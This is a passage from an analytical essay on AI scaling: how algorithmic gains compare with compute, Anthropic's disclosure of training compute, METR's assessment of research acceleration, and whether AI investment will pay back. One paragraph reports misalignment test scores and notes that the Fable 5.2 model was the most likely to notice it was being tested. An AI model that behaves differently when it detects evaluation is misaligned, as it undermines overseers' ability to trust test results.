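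They found most of it by training models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes a text one token after another. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage is modest in small models and enormous in large ones. An example with invented exponents shows how this works. Suppose that two methods do equally well at some small amount of compute, and that from there the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.12 for the old method and 0.15 for the new one. To match the old method at *m* times the starting compute, the new one needs only *m*^0.8 times:

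| Old method's compute, relative to the start | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 250 | 4 times |
| 1 million | 63,000 | 16 times |
| 1 billion | 16 million | 63 times |

After allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain for the largest models. Developers of small models gained far less, roughly as much as from better hardware.

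*Algorithmic progress in language models* had also considered changing exponents and judged their effect negligible. The two results conflict less than they seem to. The earlier study fitted equations to other people's published results, which is a weak way to detect a change in slope. Gundlach and colleagues also found little change in slope for most innovations other than the transformer, although the exceptions account for most of the total.

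It is hard to give compute a definite share of the credit when efficiency gains depend on scale. Suppose that over two years a company used ten times the compute and became six times as efficient each year, or 36 times in all. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 39% of the progress. But if part of the 36-fold gain exists only in large models, a company that had kept its runs small would have missed that part as well as the direct gain from compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case, in which better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Ability is then whichever is smaller, the quality of the methods or the amount of compute, and it makes no sense to assign each a share of the progress.

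### Small models that catch up

Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, takes the efficiency gains as evidence against scaling. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between compute and performance has become unreliable, because small models keep overtaking much larger ones from a year or two before. She also points out that developers can often remove most of a model's parameters after training with little harm, which suggests that large models use their capacity wastefully. (Hooker has an interest here as well, having co-founded a company that is trying to build models that adapt cheaply.)

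One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which Llama 3 8B overtook within a year although it had a fraction of the parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to compute. The rule *C* ≈ 6*ND* gives these amounts, with the open model BLOOM added for comparison:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
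| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon but used only about five times less compute. Llama 3 8B also used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM. The small model's apparent win over larger ones is therefore partly the result of its developer using compute to train on more tokens instead of adding parameters. A fivefold reduction in compute in about seven months is still impressive.

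Hooker's comparisons also set an old large model against a new small one, so they show that methods improved, but not what extra compute would have added to the new methods. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B are a better comparison for that, because Meta trained them at the same time, on the same 15 trillion tokens and with nearly the same methods. The 70B model used about nine times as much compute. It answered 82.0% of MMLU's questions correctly, compared with 68.4% for the 8B model, so it made 43% fewer errors. Extra compute therefore made a large difference in 2024.

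Developers also use large models to improve small ones. Meta used Llama 2's ratings of document quality to train the filters that selected Llama 3's data. Patel thinks this kind of reuse explains why open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect training examples by querying a public model, but they can't learn its training methods that way. If Patel is right, small models catch up as fast as they do partly because of the compute used to train large ones.

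### What the 10²⁶ disclosure adds

The strongest evidence that methods have mattered more than the size of a run is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by 机器之心, said that many of these models used far fewer and that some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan said that most of the growth in ability had come from algorithmic progress. He thought that a developer with no limit on its pace of research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

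Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Karpathy's factor of ten would put GPT-4.5's pretraining at about 2 × 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 169.9. If Fable 5 was among the models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it did much better than GPT-4.5 with less than half the compute, even counting its reinforcement learning.

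The disclosure matters for regulation because laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. The company also wants regulators to look at what models can do instead of how much compute they took. The figures support that position, so Anthropic had a motive to publish them, but that doesn't make them less informative.

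An upper limit on Anthropic's training compute doesn't show whether that compute was growing. Anthropic hasn't published the compute of its earlier models, so it might have increased its runs severalfold between 2024 and 2026 and still have stayed under 10²⁶. Size also still helps among models of the same generation. Anthropic put Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 through later training in the same batch, and those with larger base models behaved better in an automated test for misaligned behaviour. Haiku scored 3.19, Sonnet 3.10, Opus 2.79 and Fable 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

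### What sped up Anthropic's progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to unreleased scores, figures on training compute and about 15 interviews.

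Mowshowitz quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. METR estimated AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The AI mostly assisted human researchers and did not yet work independently.

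METR's finding is about the change in the speed of progress, so it doesn't show that compute no longer matters. Suppose a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year, 5 from growing compute and 5 from better methods, and now rises by 19. If compute is growing as steadily as before, it still provides 5 points, but its share has dropped from a half to about a quarter. AI use would account for 80% of the extra 9 points, or 38% of all the progress. These numbers are invented, and the public report doesn't contain the real ones.

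METR had not expected the speed-up. It had thought that a marked acceleration would take a remarkable increase in something other than compute, because of diminishing returns and the field's reliance on growing compute, according to uncutnews.ch's German version of its report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also saw no sign that a lack of data, training compute or compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This assessment is directly relevant to the sceptics' third step, but METR's view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

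Other reasons for caution are that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most here. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap.

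### Compute outside the final training run

Continued progress doesn't prove that adding compute to training runs caused it, because data and methods could account for all the improvement. Pointing to better models is therefore not enough to answer the sceptics.

The best reply is that better data and methods also require compute. Kaplan himself describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and 机器之心 explains that companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. To find out whether a new filter or optimizer works, a company has to train models with it. Gundlach and colleagues add that some of the most valuable improvements show up only in large models, so a company with little compute might never discover them. If AI now does part of the research, the inference compute it uses is also an input to research.

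Companies have to choose between these uses. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* examines why OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied around half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. OpenAI's decision shows that it expected a better return elsewhere, but is little evidence of whether the larger run would have worked.

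Suppose a company can use 10²⁷ operations in a year. It could put them all into one training run, or use 90% for experiments and data and train a model with the remaining 10²⁶. The smaller run produces the better model if the research makes training more than ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold gain takes about 15 months, so the large run produces the better model in the first year. But the company can reuse the better methods in every later run, while one large run mostly benefits only that model and whatever its developer makes from it.

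Nine tenths of the compute went into finding the better methods used in the smaller model, so the company could not have achieved the same result with a tenth of its chips. Outsiders who know only the size of the final run would miss this and credit the model's success entirely to better methods. But the whole gain can't be attributed to scaling either, because the scaling laws predict what a larger run will achieve with a fixed method, but no comparable law predicts what another thousand experiments will find.

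Measuring compute's share would require training models of several sizes with the same data and methods, and publishing how much compute went into developing those methods. METR saw figures on training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work and the company's records of its efficiency gains. Anthropic could probably make a decent estimate from these but has not published one.

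## Whether the investment pays: the venture capitalists' argument

Outsiders can't tell how much of AI's recent progress came from extra compute, but investors paid for the compute and want their money back. The last step of the sceptics' argument is that investors won't get it back. Roger McNamee reaches this conclusion without relying on the earlier steps about loss, ability and data.

### McNamee's case

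McNamee set out his case in a 2025 essay for the Guardian. According to Wilkins's *Longtime Investor Warns the AI Industry Is Set to Collapse*, McNamee wrote that technology companies would have put more than $700 billion into language models by the end of that year, and would probably spend as much again in 2026. Five or six companies were building products that he considers "essentially identical". Each needs a worldwide monopoly in AI to sustain its market value, and they can't all have one. He therefore expects many of them, perhaps most, to fail "even if the technology delivers on its promise".

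Suppose a monopoly on AI would be worth $1 trillion, and investors value each of five competitors as if it will win that monopoly. The investors are then paying a total of $5 trillion for something worth $1 trillion, so together they will lose $4 trillion even if the winner's technology works as well as its makers promised.

This calculation does not depend on scaling. McNamee's argument may even get stronger the more reliably scaling works, because any company with enough money could then build an equally good model.

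The weak point of the venture capitalists' argument is the assumption that only one company can win. Several companies can share a large market at a profit if their products differ or if customers find it inconvenient to switch. Failure would also hurt some companies more than others. Wilkins lists the competitors as Google, Amazon, Meta, xAI and the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, so a failed AI project would hurt their shareholders but wouldn't put them out of business, whereas OpenAI has no such profits to fall back on.

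### How better models can lose money

Companies can lose money on better models in the kind of price war Marcus predicted. Suppose a new model does work worth $100 billion a year to its users and costs $20 billion a year to run. A company without rivals might charge $70 billion and keep $50 billion, which would soon repay its training costs. If four other companies offer an equally good model, each can win customers by charging a little less, until users together pay not much more than $20 billion. The users then get nearly all the benefit, and none of the five companies recovers what it spent on training.

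A company can also earn more without improving its model. If it earns $50 a year from each of 100 million users, after running costs, it has $5 billion to spend on training or pay out to investors. If the number of users triples while the model stays the same, it has $15 billion. Its rivals' models would have to stay the same too, or the users would leave. But if progress slowed across the industry, companies could spend less on training runs and use their chips for longer. Diminishing returns might then make AI more profitable, at least for companies whose investors hadn't paid a price that assumed they would build general intelligence.

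### Storm's link between scaling and the bubble

Storm, unlike McNamee, makes the investment depend on scaling. In September 2025, Storm (2025), in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, gave rapidly diminishing returns as the reason why the bubble was about to burst. That December, Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, offered a fuller case with four parts:

- Revenue will not cover the planned spending of more than $5 trillion over five years, and the cost of running models is rising faster than revenue.
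- Companies will have to borrow heavily to buy chips that may be obsolete within two or three years.
- Suppliers can't provide enough workers, transformers and grid connections, so a large data centre might take seven years or more to build instead of two.
- More chips will not produce general intelligence or products that people can trust.

Only the last of these is about scaling. The other three could be true even if every added chip improved the models as much as the one before.

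Storm supports the point about revenue with other people's estimates. JP Morgan calculated that the industry would need $650 billion a year, indefinitely, for a 10% return on its investments up to 2030. The consultancy Bain put the need at $2 trillion a year by 2030 and expected revenue to fall $800 billion short. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated that OpenAI's revenue would have to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $983 billion in 2030 to support its plan to spend $1.4 trillion, which Storm calls insane. The Nerve recounts that when a podcaster asked Sam Altman how OpenAI could afford the plan, Altman offered to find a buyer for the man's shares.

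The argument about running costs is less convincing. Storm reports that the cost of a million tokens fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025, but that a typical business query grew from fewer than 220 tokens in 2021 to about 22,000 with reasoning models. On these figures, the cost of a query doubled from about 0.44 cents to 0.88 cents, well short of the tenfold rise in costs over two years that he also cites. He also writes that 100 times as many tokens take 200 times as many operations, but the number of operations per token doesn't change, so the factor is 100. A company can afford the doubled cost if its customers will pay more than twice as much for an answer.

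Storm also quotes people who disagreed with him. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no bubble and that the growing demand for AI was structural, not speculative. The investment firm BlackRock argued that today's technology leaders have a financial stability that the companies of the late 1990s lacked. Both have an interest in the boom, since Nvidia sells the chips and BlackRock manages money invested in the shares. BlackRock's point was still reasonable in 2025. JP Morgan thought that the largest companies' cash flow and the market for high-grade bonds could probably cover the roughly $700 billion that data centres would need in 2026. It expected the need to exceed $1.4 trillion by 2030, more than those sources could supply.

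### Circular deals

The Bloomberg chart that Cadwalladr used accompanied an October 2025 article by Emily Forgash and Agnee Ghosh on what they called circular deals. Storm describes several. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which promised to lease millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI also buys computing power from Oracle, which buys chips from Nvidia. To win OpenAI as a customer, the chipmaker AMD gave it the right to buy 10% of AMD at a penny a share.

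To see why this worries people, suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, which spends it all on Nvidia chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales, but it has in effect swapped chips that cost $3 billion to make for a stake in OpenAI. If investors treat the sales as ordinary demand and value Nvidia at 20 times its annual sales, its market value rises by $200 billion. If OpenAI then fails to find enough paying customers, Nvidia loses the sales, the stake and the $200 billion.

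But if OpenAI finds customers, Nvidia will have invested early in a growing business, so circular deals don't show that an investment will fail. They make it harder to see how much demand comes from outside the companies involved, and they increase both gains and losses.

Accounting can add to the effect. DSHR's Blog (2026) points out that Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and others have counted the rising value of their stakes in AI companies as income. If OpenAI raised money at a lower valuation than before, these companies would have to report losses. This had not happened by December 2026. OpenAI had reduced the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, still well above the roughly $750 billion of an earlier round.

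How much money comes in from outside matters most. Storm thought it was very little, estimating that only about $3 billion of OpenAI's $13 billion revenue in 2025 came from people and businesses paying for ChatGPT. He put the number of individual subscribers at 4 million, or 5% of 800 million weekly users, but 5% of 800 million is 40 million. Planet Earth and Beyond's *OpenAI's Insane Scaling Problem*, which is just as sceptical about the company, uses the correct number and gets $9.6 billion a year from subscriptions at $20 a month. If that is roughly right, most of OpenAI's revenue already came from individual subscribers.

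### Revenue in the following year

Anthropic's results were much better than the sceptics expected, and better than the company expected. In December 2025 it was raising money at a valuation of $300 billion and was on course to break even in two years, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that it hoped for annualised revenue of about $26 billion in 2026. Its revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion, a rate of $46 billion a year, and it made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion.

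These results come from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The figures below are from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026):

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
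| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | $2.01 | $0.55 |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |

The third row contradicts Storm's claim that the cost of running models rises faster than revenue. He relied on the critic Ed Zitron's estimates that OpenAI had spent about $12.4 billion on running its models over seven quarters while earning at least $6.8 billion. (Microsoft said the numbers weren't quite right but didn't correct them.) That is $1.82 spent per dollar of revenue, and Storm concluded that OpenAI's revenue would cover these costs "approximately never". Anthropic was in a similar position in early 2025, but its spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.01 to $0.55 in a year, and its figure includes the compute for training.

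Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but the loss is weaker evidence of a bubble than its size suggests. Most of it, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge for notes and similar instruments that investors can exchange for shares. The charge involved no spending and went up mainly because the company had become more valuable.

The money came from a broad group of customers, including nearly 12,000 organisations that were each spending at least $100,000 a year, up from fewer than 1,000 the year before. This is good evidence of demand from outside the circle of chipmakers and cloud companies, though some of the customers may be start-ups spending investors' money. Anthropic also still has close ties to that circle. Amazon and Google own stakes in it, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

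OpenAI's results were more mixed. Forlini (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion in cash over the year, more than it had planned.

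Annualised revenue is a loose measure that extends revenue from a recent period to a full year, which makes a growing company look larger than its yearly accounts do. OpenAI announced an annualised $20 billion for 2025, but the blog Planet Earth and Beyond doubted this because the company had taken in only $4.3 billion in the first half. The two figures are compatible. If monthly revenue rose steadily from $0.5 billion in January to $1.67 billion in December, the December figure would be $20 billion when annualised, while the whole year would bring in $13 billion, with $4.6 billion of it in the first half. The blog's other reason for doubt is stronger. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and the payments in the first half of 2025 imply revenue of only about $2.3 billion for that period.

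On the same loose measure, OpenAI grew 2.5-fold between the end of 2025 and November 2026. Tunguz's target of $983 billion in 2030 requires about 2.4-fold growth every year for five years, so OpenAI kept up with this seemingly impossible path in the first year. It would have to grow that fast for four more years from a much larger base, and it has just had two months without growth.

OpenAI has also committed to around $750 billion in computing by the end of the decade, according to the full Wall Street Journal text carried by Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Over four years that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. Its cash of more than $130 billion would last nearly three years at the present rate of loss, but it would run out sooner if spending rose to that level before revenue did.

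The Journal attributes the stall largely to a poor reception for GPT-6.2. By OpenAI's measurements, the model predicted the company's code much better than o3 did. Anyone who judged the investment by the loss curve would have expected a commercial success.

The episode also shows that McNamee was too quick to call the products essentially identical, because customers noticed differences. One early tester whom Forlini quotes hated some aspects of GPT-6.2 and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. But McNamee was probably right that no company will have a lasting monopoly. If one unpopular release is enough to stop OpenAI's growth, its customers can leave easily. Google's new Neon model was also gaining users, and Amazon had just released an open model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have cut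 the prices of some models.

### A payback calculation

Whether revenue on this scale is enough depends on what companies have spent and how long their equipment lasts. Storm reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expected to invest about $380 billion in 2025. Treat all of it as AI equipment, although some went on other things. Assume that investors want a return of 10% a year, and that the equipment earns the same amount every year until it is worthless. The yearly revenue needed is then

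revenue = investment × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−*L*) / margin

where *L* is the lifetime in years. The margin is the share of customers' payments left after electricity, staff and every other cost except the equipment. With a lifetime of five years, the equipment has to bring in $100 billion a year. If the margin is 60%, customers have to pay $167 billion.

| Lifetime of the equipment | Revenue needed at a 60% margin | Revenue needed at a 40% margin |
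| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | $365 billion a year | $547 billion a year |
| 3 years | $255 billion a year | $382 billion a year |
| 5 years | $167 billion a year | $251 billion a year |

How long chips stay useful matters about as much as any of the sceptics' claims about models. If chips become obsolete in two years, as Storm fears, the same investment needs more than twice the annual revenue it would need if they lasted five. But chips become obsolete that quickly only if newer ones do the same work much more cheaply, which would also make the next increase in compute cheaper. If computing power is scarce, companies can keep using older chips for longer.

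The Journal reports that OpenAI earns less than Anthropic, which puts their combined revenue above $100 billion a year. That is more than three times their level at the end of 2025, and more than the $85 billion that S&P Global had forecast for the whole generative AI market in 2029, a forecast Storm called upbeat. But it is still below the lowest figure in the table, which covers only the equipment from 2025. If companies spent another $700 billion in 2026, as JP Morgan projected, the revenue needed would be about $475 billion, assuming a five-year lifetime and a 60% margin.

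This comparison is somewhat unfair to the industry because it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from their own AI products, and any extra income from better advertising or search. But adding the cloud companies' income from OpenAI and Anthropic would be wrong, because that money comes from the same customers or from investors.

The formula also helps check the estimates that Storm cites. For an investment of $5 trillion, with a five-year lifetime and a 60% margin, it gives a required revenue of $2.2 trillion a year, close to Bain's figure. JP Morgan's $650 billion looks too low, because a 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion, which leaves only $150 billion a year to run all the data centres and replace their chips. Storm's sources may therefore have understated how much revenue the investment needs, even though he underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

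Spending has kept growing too. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it can't be used in the formula above. According to the same report, the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more than their businesses bring in. That weakens BlackRock's 2025 reply. Both companies are still profitable, but they have to borrow or use up savings to keep building at this pace, as Storm predicted.

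Customers' results are another reason for caution. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown. Companies are unlikely to keep increasing their spending on AI if it never improves their results. But the survey doesn't show how large the effect was for the companies that did benefit, and a small number of heavy users could provide much of the revenue. In September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier.

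Whether the investment pays also depends on whose it is. Nvidia has already been paid for the chips. *Buy Nvidia Now, Before Jensen Huang Testifies* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year before. The companies that bought the chips won't know for years whether they made a profit.

### Share prices and undated forecasts

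Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion in October 2025. A year later its shares were at a record high, after a strong revenue outlook and the largest share buyback in history, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). By 3 December 2026 the company was worth $3.64 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *Think Apple Had No Business Surpassing Nvidia in Market Cap?* (2026), and the shares fell another 8% the next day.

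Between October 2025 and December 2026, Nvidia's sales doubled while its value fell by more than a quarter. Investors went from paying about $22 for each dollar of its annual sales to paying about $8. They had become less confident that the sales would last, or less willing to pay for them. Nvidia's value fell on 4 December partly because of the report of OpenAI's stall and partly because of a controversy over Huang, who had testified before a Senate committee the day before.

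A share price reflects expectations about demand, competition, interest rates, regulation and management, so even a correct belief about scaling may have little effect on it. Nvidia's share price would have been a misleading measure of scaling on two occasions. The company's market value first reached $5 trillion during the long flat stretch in OpenAI's pretraining loss, and it fell by a third in the autumn of 2026, when the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were falling quickly.

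Share prices can even fall because the technology has improved. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that its model could compete with those of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and said the model had cost less than $6 million to develop. Storm recounts that technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. Investors had learned that good models might need fewer expensive chips, which was bad news for chipmakers even though it suggested that a dollar could buy more AI capability.

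Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most in history. The shares fell below their offer price at one point and were 45% above it by 3 December. Investors' views on scaling are unlikely to have changed that much twice in two weeks.

Falling prices wouldn't settle McNamee's argument either, unless he had said how far they should fall and by when. He gave no date, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) similarly warned of costs "regardless of when and how the bubble bursts". Anyone who made such a forecast can say the crash is still to come if prices rise for another five years, and both sides can claim to have been right if prices fall by a third and recover.

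Such a forecast also has to get the timing right to be useful to an investor. Suppose someone sells a share at $100 because it is in a bubble, and the price rises to $200 before falling by 40% to $120. The bubble did burst, but the seller would have done better to keep the share. Storm's favourite warning sign, the ratio of American share prices to average profits over ten years, has this problem. The ratio has passed 30 only six times since 1871, and falls of 20% to 89% followed the first five. It passed 30 for the sixth time in December 2023 and was still rising when he wrote two years later.

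Storm made a more testable prediction than McNamee when he wrote in September 2025 that the bubble was about to burst. Nvidia's shares reached a new record more than a year later, so he was wrong about the timing, even if a crash comes later. McNamee's claim would be as testable if he said, for example, that most of the competing companies will have written off the bulk of their AI investments by the end of 2030. Until then, the payback calculation suggests three things to watch: how long chips stay in profitable use, what margin remains after price cuts, and whether customers' payments grow faster than the spending they have to cover.
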